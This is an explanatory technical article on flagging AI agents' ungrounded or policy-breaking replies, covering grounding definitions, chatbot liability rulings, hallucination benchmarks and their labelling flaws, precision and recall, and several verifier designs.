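# Flagging ungrounded answers from AI agents: confidence scores and business-rule guardrails

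## Agents, retrieved context and the two kinds of check

An AI agent is software in which a large language model answers questions and carries out tasks using outside documents and tools. The model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies use agents to answer customers, search internal records, book appointments and issue refunds. An agent's reply can contain statements that none of its documents support, or promise something that the company's rules forbid. To catch such replies before a customer reads them, engineers add guardrails, which are checks separate from the agent's text generation that can flag, change or block an output.

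### How an agent answers

Suppose an airline customer asks about a refund. The software around the model, often called the orchestration code, puts the question into a prompt with the company's standing instructions. It then searches the airline's documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. Many systems use a vector database, which stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

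If the answer also depends on facts about the individual customer, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up this booking". The orchestration code runs the call and appends the result to the prompt. Searches and tool calls can alternate many times. The cycle ends when the model writes a reply or a tool call that changes something outside the conversation, such as a refund order.

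The passages, database records and tool results that reach the model this way make up the retrieved context. The model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each from probabilities it computes from the whole prompt. Nothing in this procedure confines the reply to the retrieved context, and what the model learned in training, its "parametric knowledge", also shapes the wording.

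### Why documents reduce invention without ending it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts retrieved passages in a model's prompt before it writes. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) credits the technique to Lewis and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020 to tie a model's output to documents. For example, a model with a refund rule in its prompt can copy the rule instead of having to reconstruct it from training or guess.

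Web search can reduce hallucination but does not eliminate it. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without web search on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, asking two follow-up questions each time. Outside programming, they required citations, split the answers into single claims and fetched the full text of the cited sources. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the content. With search, the average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. On legal questions, however, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate was slightly higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

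Most of the errors that remained with search were claims with content that the cited source did not support. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still had unsupported content. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking had a bad-reference rate of 6.4%, and 51.6% of its claims had unsupported content. Checking only that the cited paper existed would have missed most of these errors. Fan and colleagues attribute them partly to PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

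A company's agent usually has the relevant text in its prompt, so tests that supply the documents are the closer comparison. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that models still frequently add unsupported or contradictory material when given the documents. Its companion, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), gives rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Three leading models of late 2025 scored only between 62% and 70% on the grounding part of Google's FACTS benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The tests differ in their documents and strictness, and all these models have since had stronger successors, so an airline can't use these figures to determine how often its own agent invents things.

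The errors have several causes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG in agents, lists passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict with one another, and the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which a model overlooks material in the middle of a long prompt. Microsoft's *Enforce Runtime Groundedness Detection*, a guide for developers, describes models filling gaps in their source data with plausible fabrications. *Faithfulness-QA* cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that models often ignore a retrieved passage that conflicts with their training, which is a problem for any company whose rules differ from industry norms.

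In an agent, an early mistake can become part of the prompt for the next step. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers.

### An airline's refund

Take an invented airline whose agent has retrieved two things.

- Policy passage: customers can cancel a non-refundable ticket for a full refund within 24 hours of booking; after that, a refund is due only if the airline cancels the flight.
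- Database record: non-refundable ticket, booked three days ago, flight operating.

The agent replies, "Your ticket is non-refundable, but you can still cancel it for a full refund, and the money will reach your card within five days."

This sentence contains three claims, a claim being the smallest part of an answer that can be supported or unsupported on its own. The database record supports the first, that the ticket is non-refundable. The context contradicts the second, that the customer can still cancel for a full refund, because the 24 hours have passed and the flight is operating. The context contains nothing about the third, the five days. The agent retrieved the right rule and the right record but still gave a wrong answer, in a fluent sentence that starts with a correct claim.

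### True, supported, allowed

Asking whether an agent's reply is right involves three separate questions: whether a claim is true, whether the retrieved context supports it, and whether the company's policy, meaning its written rules on what an agent may say or do, allows it. A claim can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

Suppose an airline's agent tells a customer that fares on her route will fall next week. The claim is true because the airline has a sale coming, but the sale isn't in the retrieved context, and company policy forbids announcing it early. On another day, the search returns last year's fare rules, which had a 48-hour window, and the agent promises 48 hours. The promise follows from the retrieved context, but it is false and current policy doesn't allow it. In a third case, a customer asks whether the lounge has showers, and the agent says yes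 without any document to support it. The lounge has no showers, so the answer is false as well as unsupported, but it breaks no rule because the airline never wrote one about showers.

An answer can also be grounded and still break a business rule. For example, a booking record may contain a fellow passenger's phone number, which the agent must not read out even though the number is correct and supported by the record.

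Researchers have names for the first two questions. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, where an output departs from verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, where it contradicts or ignores the context it was given, or makes up information that isn't in it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness only by the retrieved context, because an auditor can then verify every claim by inspecting the documents alone. This definition suits a business whose documents are the authoritative record. For example, an airline sets its own refund rule, so a model's general knowledge of airlines is not evidence of what that rule is.

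Fan and colleagues use a broader definition, counting an output as grounded if either the context or the model's parametric knowledge supports it. They object that the narrower test, which counts only the context, partly measures whether a model keeps to the given text when told to, and so may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. This objection seems fair when comparing models. It has less force for a company deciding whether to send a particular reply, since the customer is misled whether the model disobeyed the instruction or hallucinated. From here on, we therefore use "grounded" and "supported" in the narrow sense that a claim follows from the retrieved context, whether or not it is true.

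### Support checks and rule checks

A support check tests whether the retrieved context supports the agent's output. A rule check tests whether the output, or an action the agent proposes, complies with the policy. Each check uses a verifier, which is a model or program separate from the agent's own generation. Neither check tests directly whether the output is true. For that, a company relies mainly on keeping its documents correct and current.

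Microsoft's guide describes how a support check runs in production. The orchestration code sends the finished response and its source documents to a detection service, which identifies the grounded and ungrounded portions. If the developers turn on correction, the service also returns a version with the ungrounded claims removed or rewritten. The developers decide beforehand whether to apply corrections silently, send the response to a human reviewer, or block it when groundedness falls below a threshold. Other support checks use the model's own probabilities or internal activity to estimate the risk that the response is unsupported. Both kinds of check often produce a confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely the output is to be right or supported.

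Rule checks on wording look for things like a promise of money or legal advice. Rule checks on actions usually take the form of a gate, a deterministic guardrail that allows or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs. If the airline's agent tried to issue the refund, a gate could compare the booking time with the current time, look up the flight's status and reject the call without interpreting the reply.

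On the airline's reply, a working support check would flag the second and third claims. A rule check would flag the second because the policy forbids that promise, but it would not flag the third, the five-day payment time, unless the airline had a rule about payment times. Both checks flag the second claim because the policy passage was in the retrieved context. If the search had returned last year's rules instead, a support check would have passed a promise that matched them, and only a check against the current policy could have stopped it. An attacker who plants misleading text in the source documents can cause the same failure. Microsoft concedes that its service does not prevent this, but argues that traceable answers make the planted text easier to find.

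### Who answers for a wrong reply

Microsoft argues that companies without a runtime check rely on users to notice errors. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it supplies the service it recommends, but courts have also been unwilling to leave error-checking to users.

The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where Air Canada excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the week, and did not get the refund.

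Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to double-check one part of it against another. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

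People often cite the Air Canada case as an example of AI hallucination, but the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. The decision does establish that the chatbot's reply didn't match the airline's published policy. A support check would have caught the mismatch only if the retrieved context included the bereavement page.

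A German case comes closer to the systems described above. In April 2025, someone asked the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, whether its two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in reply to further questions it produced two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The two men had no specialist qualification at all, and the website had never claimed one for them. According to the company's account in the judgment, available from the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the developers had used only the company's website texts and FAQs, held in a vector database. The site had at some point advertised that other doctors at the company held specialist titles, which may have led to the false answers, though the judges did not trace their source.

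In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible under unfair competition law. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, much as the Canadian tribunal had (DLA Piper, 2026). It also rejected the defence that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check the answers. After the complaint, the company had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist), and had added a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The judges treated this easy repair as proof that the company had controlled the chatbot all along and could have made the same changes before launch. The ruling was not final in June 2026, when the law firm CMS noted that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That month another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and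 also rejected the defence that users can check the answers (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*).

The two chatbot rulings give a company somewhat different reasons to run checks. Moffatt's claim depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a record of checking might have helped its defence. The Hamm court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, and by that reasoning a check helps mainly when it stops the false statement.

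### Counting a check's mistakes

Aesthetify's filter was the crudest kind of rule check, and it would also suppress a correct answer about a doctor who does hold the title. That error is a false block, in which a check stops an output that is supported and allowed. The opposite error is a false approval, in which a check lets through an output that is unsupported or forbidden. Researchers summarize the two errors with several measures. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported.

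| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.71. The false-positive rate is the share of supported claims that the verifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. AUC, also written AUROC, applies to verifiers that give a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

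AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A verifier can therefore have an excellent AUC but poor calibration. For example, answers it scores at 80% may be right far less often. Some papers count supported claims as the positive class, which changes what precision and recall measure.

Precision depends on how common the errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the verifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 8 and wrongly flag about 50 supported claims. Its precision would drop from 64% to about 14%, and a human reviewer would see about six false alarms for every real error.

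## What it means for an answer to be supported by its context

The counts in the last table depend on someone first sorting the claims into supported and unsupported. People often disagree on how to sort them, partly because they overlook errors and partly because they mean different things by "supported".

### Entailment and weaker readings

A context supports a claim if it entails it, so that anyone who accepted everything in the context would also have to accept the claim. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to label each claim as entailed if it follows from the context, contradicted if it conflicts with the context, or baseless if the context doesn't settle it. An answer counts as hallucinated if even one of its claims is contradicted or baseless.

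An answer is supported by its context if it follows from the context in the everyday sense, so a reader may use arithmetic and the ordinary meanings of words. A context showing that a booking is three days old supports the answer that it is more than 24 hours old, even if no document contains that sentence.

Consistency is one of the weaker tests that are easy to confuse with support. The airline agent's promise that the money will arrive within five days doesn't conflict with the airline's documents, but a promise of five minutes wouldn't either. A check for consistency alone would pass any invented claim on a subject that the documents don't cover.

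An answer can be relevant to the question without being supported by its context. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, scores the two separately, as "relevance" and "grounding". The source text in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. If a user asks for Japan's capital, "London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "London is the capital of the UK" is grounded but irrelevant.

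Citing a source isn't support either. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the very page that contradicted it.

### Contradictions and additions

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 model responses in which annotators marked the unsupported words. It divides both contradictions and baseless additions into evident and subtle cases. These examples come from the paper and are slightly shortened.

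| Label | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The restaurant's record has reservations set to "false" | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | It is a hassle to find a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The record has takeout set to "true" | Customers can enjoy takeout and delivery |
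| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

An evident conflict is easy to verify against the source. A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, often by swapping one term for another. Evident baseless information is an invented detail, while subtle baseless information adds an inference or a common assumption to the source. The line between evident and subtle is not always clear. For example, one source mentioned a bar's "amazing happy hour", and a model added that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Niu and colleagues classify this as subtle, although the invented hours seem at least as evident as the invented delivery service.

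The labels also don't measure harm. A mention of cooked onions harms nobody, but an airline's agent that wrote "within 24 hours of departure" instead of "within 24 hours of booking" would make a subtle error that costs a customer the fare.

Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts in RAGTruth, especially in question answering, so a checker that looked only for contradictions would miss most of the errors. A model can also contradict its context by denying that the answer is there. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, describe a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The passages gave a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but the model replied that the question could not be answered from them. Vukovic and colleagues class this as an evident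 conflict, although the question asked for an average and the passages gave only a typical range.

### Hard cases

Suppose the airline's agent again has the cancellation rule, which allows a full refund within 24 hours of booking and after that only if the airline cancels the flight. The strict verdict below requires that the context as a whole entail the claim, while the lenient verdict requires only that a sensible employee with the same documents might say the same thing.

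| Reply | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "We'll refund the card you paid with." (The rule doesn't mention how the airline pays.) | Unsupported | Supported |
| "I'm sorry your plans have changed." | Unsupported | Nothing to check |
| "You can cancel a non-refundable ticket for a full refund." | Unsupported, because it drops the time limit | Supported as a short version |
| "You booked an hour ago, so you can cancel for a full refund." (Another section excludes group bookings, and this is one.) | Contradicted | Supported by the main rule |
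| "You have 24 hours to cancel." (A second passage gives 48.) | Unsupported | Supported by one passage |
| "Heathrow is west of London." (True, but not in the documents.) | Unsupported | Acceptable |
| "You have 48 hours to cancel." (Quoted from last year's rules, the only ones retrieved.) | Supported, unless the context shows that the rules have expired | Supported |
| "Your 24 hours have passed." | Supported if the context has the rule, the booking time and the current time | Supported |

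Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, told their annotators to accept paraphrase, arithmetic and conclusions reached by reasoning from the source. If a source says that a company will pick, pack and ship products, then "the company handles fulfillment logistics" is supported. The refund to the customer's card is a weaker inference, because the airline might pay in vouchers. A company that states prices or legal rights would want a strict standard that rejects such inferences, but a team that uses a model to summarize its meetings would probably find that standard far too strict.

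**Conversational phrasing.** Chen and colleagues label remarks that don't bear on the question "supplementary" and count them as faithful. Most customer service teams would agree. However, "Don't worry, we'll get your money back" is a promise in a friendly tone, and a checker that skips pleasantries could skip it too.

If an answer omits the 24-hour limit from the refund rule, it turns a limited right into a general one. A copywriter might accept the shorter version, but a company that has to honour it would not. Yu and colleagues therefore keep negations, quantities, times and hedges when they split an answer into claims, though they concede that their checker can still miss a reply that turns a hedged statement into a certain one. An answer can also pass a strict check and still mislead by omission. "You can get a full refund within 24 hours of booking" follows from the context, but a customer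 whose flight the airline cancelled a week later could wrongly conclude that she gets nothing.

Software that compares a claim with one passage at a time can miss exceptions stated elsewhere in the context, so it will tend towards the lenient verdict on the group booking, whether or not its developers wanted that. The only advantage of this method is that it takes less work than checking the whole context. If the search never returned the section on groups, the strict verdict is also "supported".

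Defining support as entailment is a problem when passages contradict each other, because in formal logic contradictory premises entail every statement. If two passages give different deadlines, an answer stating either one counts as supported. A strict reader can require the answer to mention the disagreement. Chen and colleagues instead had their annotators resolve it by weighing each source's date, origin and authority, which works only if the context contains that information. Yu and colleagues report that their checker sometimes flags faithful answers when passages conflict. A compliance officer might accept those false blocks as a reason to clean up the documents, while a support manager with a messy archive would want the checker to let such answers through.

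Niu and colleagues count true claims from a model's memory as hallucinations, because models often get detailed facts wrong and their knowledge can be out of date. They also tag these claims "implicit_true" so that others can treat them differently. The tag covers 1,928 of the 14,289 marked spans (13.5%), and about 29% of the marked spans in question answering. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) counts the tagged spans as unsupported in its main analysis and removes them in a second one. Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms but not specific people, dates or events. They therefore label an answer "not mentioned" when it identifies Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer, because the article doesn't give his job. A homework helper could reasonably accept true claims from memory, and an airline could accept them about geography but hardly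 about its own fees.

When a model correctly reports an outdated document, someone testing the model would want the verdict "supported". The airline would want to stop the sentence, and its rule check should do that.

Most useful replies about a customer's own booking combine a rule with the customer's record. An auditor might prefer a narrower standard than either column, under which a single passage must support each claim, because one passage is easy to inspect, but that standard would reject most of these replies. Yu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a claim about extending a free trial follows only from three sentences read together.

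Models can also misread empty fields in records. In RAGTruth's restaurant data, they often treat an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues mark this as baseless because the value is unknown, and this error accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans on that task. A model could make the same mistake with a blank "refundable" field in a booking record.

### Amazon's two tiers

AWS lets developers make a version of this choice in a setting. Its contextual grounding check gives each response a grounding score and blocks responses that score below a threshold the developer sets. In the Classic tier, AWS lowers the score for anything the source does not state, "including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing". By that wording, Classic is stricter than entailment, because it would lower the score even for an entailed inference such as "your 24 hours have passed". The Standard tier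 supports replies that include reasoning or conversation, and it scores differently worded replies with the same meaning more consistently.

AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends the Standard tier when strict grounding blocks too many valid responses. It suggests developers might stay with the Classic tier if they have tuned their thresholds for it and haven't yet tested them on Standard. The same reply can score differently in the two tiers, so a threshold of 0.7 can block it in one and allow it in the other.

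A guardrail defaults to Classic if the developer doesn't specify a tier, even when updating a Standard guardrail. A company can therefore adopt the strict definition by accident and notice only that its agent has started blocking polite and correct replies.

### How Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth

Much of the research on support checks uses RAGTruth, so its labels have influenced what counts as a good checker. Niu and colleagues collected 2,965 inputs for three tasks:

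- answering everyday questions from three web passages,
- writing an overview of a business from its Yelp data and customer reviews,
- summarizing news articles.

RAGTruth contains 17,790 responses, collected by giving every input to six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Nobody asked the models to make errors, which matters because Chen and colleagues found planted errors far easier to detect. The same kind of trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset of deliberate errors and 0.671 on RAGTruth's question-answering part.

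The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar fields and earned $25 an hour. Two of them independently marked the unsupported spans in each response and gave each span one of the four labels. If the two differed considerably, the response got a third review. The annotators found at least one unsupported span in 43.1% of the responses. The rate was highest for the business overviews, at 68.6%. Today's models would produce a different mix of errors, probably with fewer of the evident ones.

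### Answers, sentences and spans

A label can apply to a whole answer, a sentence or a span of words. The airline agent's original reply was a single sentence, so an answer-level or sentence-level label marks all of it as unsupported. Span-level labels mark only the promise of a refund and the five days.

Researchers often derive a label for the whole answer from labels on its spans or sentences. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats a RAGTruth answer as hallucinated if it has any marked span, and acknowledges that this discards the type and severity of the error. Chen and colleagues label each sentence and give the answer the strictest of those labels. Such rules make long answers more likely to fail. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with ten claims would fail about 40% of the time.

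Converting coarse labels to finer ones introduces errors. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG dataset with human labels fine enough for word-by-word testing. For a second dataset with only sentence labels, the researchers marked every token in a bad sentence as hallucinated. In the airline's reply, that method would also mark the correct statement that the ticket is non-refundable.

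Annotators find it harder to agree on finer-grained labels. RAGTruth's annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error, but only 78.8% of the time on which spans were wrong. Judging individual sentences is also hard, at least with long sources. Some of Chen and colleagues' source texts ran to 94,000 characters, and their trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

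An answer-level label is enough for blocking a reply, but repairing one requires span labels, which mark the words to change. Span labels can only mark words that are present, so if a reply leaves out a condition, the annotator has to mark the words that became too broad without it.

### What the first annotators missed

Later reviewers found that RAGTruth's annotators had missed many errors. Blue Guardrails' 2025 dataset *ragtruth-plus-plus* (RAGTruth++) contains new labels for 408 of the question-answering and summary responses. Two annotators reviewed each response independently, and the number of unsupported spans rose from 86 to 865. The new annotators probably also applied a stricter standard, since missed errors alone can hardly explain a tenfold increase.

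Yu and colleagues then relabelled nearly all of the test set, 2,675 responses, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model judged every response, and they kept the original label wherever the model agreed with it. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 1,546 cases (58%) where it disagreed. In 676 of these, they found at least one error in a response that originally had none marked. The new labels mark 1.68 times as many responses as hallucinated as the original labels did, and 3.1 times as many spans.

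Many of the added spans mark small errors. One source describes an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another names a plaintiff "Joe Doe", which the model changed to the more familiar "John Doe". Generalizations that go beyond the source are the largest group, at 39% of the 3,540 added spans. Another 18% are inferences stated as fact, which strict and lenient readers could still judge differently.

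These labels call for some caution because Yu and colleagues test their own checker on them, and a language model chose which cases they reviewed. They inspected only 70 of the cases where the model agreed with the original label and found over 98% correct, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of a few percent. Models also make different mistakes from people. In *LEMON* (2026), a model that labeled new responses in the RAGTruth style mostly flagged too much and rarely missed a clear error. Having people review the model's objections, as Yu and colleagues did, seems a reasonable way to combine the two.

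### What missing labels do to precision

If a checker correctly flags an error that the annotators missed, the benchmark counts the flag as a false positive, which lowers the checker's measured precision.

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a checker flagged 916 of the 2,700 responses in RAGTruth's test set. By the original labels, 740 of these contained an error and 176 were clean. The checker missed another 203 responses labelled as containing errors. These counts give a rough precision of 80.8% and recall of 78.5%.

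Under the original labels, 1,757 of the 2,700 responses are clean, but Yu and colleagues found unlabeled errors in 676 of those 1,757, or about 38%. If the same share of the checker's 176 apparent false alarms were real errors, its precision would rise to about 88%, but its recall would fall to about 50%, because most of the newly found errors would be in responses it had passed. Even if all 176 were real errors, recall would reach only 57%.

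This may partly explain why, on the original labels, a model simply prompted to look for errors often has high recall and low precision. In a test by Vukovic and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 97.5% of the labelled errors in question answering, but only 30.1% of the answers it flagged had a labelled error. They attribute this to a tendency to over-predict hallucinations. The *LEMON* result suggests that the tendency is real, but some of those flags were probably correct.

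Incomplete labels distort tests of retrieval in a similar way. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), many passages counted as irrelevant only because no annotator had seen them. With the three strongest search methods, a model's AUC for predicting whether the passages could answer the question was 0.07 to 0.10 lower under these labels than under labels that took the passages' content into account.

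Letting a model write the missing labels is cheap, but it can bias the scores in the other direction. Chen and colleagues scored an LLM judge, prompted with a few worked examples, against both human and model-written labels for the same answers. Its F1 was 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the model-written ones. The model-written labels were only about 75% accurate, so most of that increase came from two language models making the same mistakes.

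## Comparing an answer with its sources

Most verifiers that compare an answer with its retrieved context work claim by claim. They split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, check whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer. Verifiers that use less compute merge or skip some of these steps.

### The steps on the airline's reply

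The airline's agent wrote, "Your ticket is non-refundable, but you can still cancel it for a full refund, and the money will reach your card within five days." The verifier first splits this into claims that someone could check without reading the rest. Splitting only at the commas would leave a claim about "the money" without specifying which money. A self-contained version would be "The refund will reach the customer's card within five days."

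Some verifiers split answers into claims with fixed grammatical rules, and others prompt a language model to do it. In RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' checker, the splitting model receives only the answer, so the documents can't influence how it words the claims.

Next, the verifier looks for evidence on each claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a pipeline that uses TF-IDF, a formula that scores a piece of text by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight. If the context is short, the verifier can simply read all of it. It then judges each claim, and on the airline's reply the verdicts should look like this:

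| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket is non-refundable. | Booking record | Supported |
| The customer can still cancel for a full refund. | 24-hour rule, plus the booking date and flight status in the record | Contradicted |
| The refund will reach the card within five days. | None | Not in the context |

The second verdict depends on two documents. If the search for evidence returned only the policy passage, the verifier would have a rule that grants full refunds on non-refundable tickets but nothing to show that the 24 hours had passed.

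### One verdict from many claims

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, which is how *HalluScan* (2026) defines its faithfulness score. The airline's reply scores 1/3, low enough for almost any threshold to stop it.

Now suppose the agent makes the same false promise of a refund in a long answer about baggage, seats and check-in, along with 19 supported claims. The score is 19/20, or 0.95, so the answer passes a threshold of 0.9, but the customer loses just as much money as before. Padding an answer with safe statements also raises its score.

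RT4CHART instead judges an answer by its worst claim, and treats a contradiction as worse than an unsupported addition. This rule blocks an answer containing the false promise, however long the answer is. But one mistaken flag is enough to block a good answer.

The two rules can give very different results for the same text. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026), a GPT-5.2 agent checked 2,760 replies by human support staff against a company's knowledge base and customer records. The agent verified 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question. The other replies weren't necessarily wrong, because about half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the data available to the agent.

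A company can apply different rules to different answers. For example, it could block any answer that makes an unsupported promise about money, and judge the rest by their share of supported claims.

### Entailment models and small fact-checkers

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train it on labeled pairs of short texts, so it does worse when the first text is a long document. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) credits an earlier system, SummaC, with reducing this mismatch by comparing texts sentence by sentence. But a sentence-by-sentence comparison can't combine the airline's rule with the booking date.

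Small fact-checkers are language models trained only to compare an answer with its sources. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic factual errors, including claims that a reader can only verify by combining several sentences. It reports that its best model, with 770 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

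Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters that also explains its verdicts. They had a large model write one claim for each of about 86,000 web documents, with half the claims supported by their document and half not. A large model and a very small one then each judged the claims and explained their verdicts. After filtering out doubtful cases, Bergeron and colleagues trained HalluGuard to prefer the large model's responses to the small one's.

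They tested it in October 2025 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labeled claims that includes part of RAGTruth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the verifier flags and the share of supported claims it passes. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Verifier | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 32 billion | 77.6% |
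| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 8 billion | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | undisclosed | 75.9% |
| HalluGuard-4B | 4 billion | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, HalluGuard's starting point | 4 billion | 73.8% |

The scores in the table differ by less than four points, so by this measure a company loses little by running a small model on its own computers. The special training raised Qwen3-4B's score by only 1.9 points. HalluGuard's average fell to 67.6% when it didn't write out its reasoning before the verdict, so it needs that step, which takes time and offsets part of a small model's speed advantage.

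HalluGuard scored 84.0% on the RAGTruth part. It caught 984 of the 1,266 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 1,396 of the 15,045 supported ones, so by these labels 59% of its flags were false alarms. That share was high despite a false-positive rate of only 9.3%, because supported claims outnumbered unsupported ones by about twelve to one. If false alarms were independent, a fully supported answer with ten claims would have only a 38% chance of passing the worst-claim rule.

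The pipeline in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* has a similar problem. Its verifier, a prompted Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, ranked claims well, with an AUC of 0.881. At the threshold the researchers used, it caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were labeled unsupported. Flagging only the claims with the very lowest scores raised that share to just 46%, and the verifier then caught 79% of the unsupported claims. Some of these false alarms are probably real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, but a company should still test a verifier on whole answers from its own agent before letting it block any.

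### Token-level detectors

A token-level detector scores each token of the answer instead of splitting the answer into claims. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a small model that takes the context, question and answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. The software then joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into a span. In the airline's reply, a perfect detector of this kind would highlight the promise of a refund and the words "within five days".

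The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters and can check 30 to 60 answers a second on a single graphics processor, fast enough to check every reply before the customer gets it. On RAGTruth, its F1 was 79.2% for whole answers and 58.9% for marking the right words. It doesn't give a reason or a passage as evidence, so a reviewer has to work out why it highlighted something.

LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, which missed some errors. When Yu and colleagues tested it on the relabelled RAGTruth++, 92% of the answers it flagged contained an error, but it caught only 23% of the answers with errors. On their own larger relabelled set, it caught 55%. Stricter labelling may explain some of the drop, but the detector had probably also learned to miss the kinds of errors that the original annotators missed.

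### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training data. The developer writes a prompt that defines what counts as support, includes the context and the answer, and asks for a verdict. Databricks' ready-made *RetrievalGroundedness judge* returns "yes" or "no" for the whole answer, with a rationale that lists the supported and unsupported statements and quotes the passages that support or contradict them. Developers can replace the underlying model by changing one setting.

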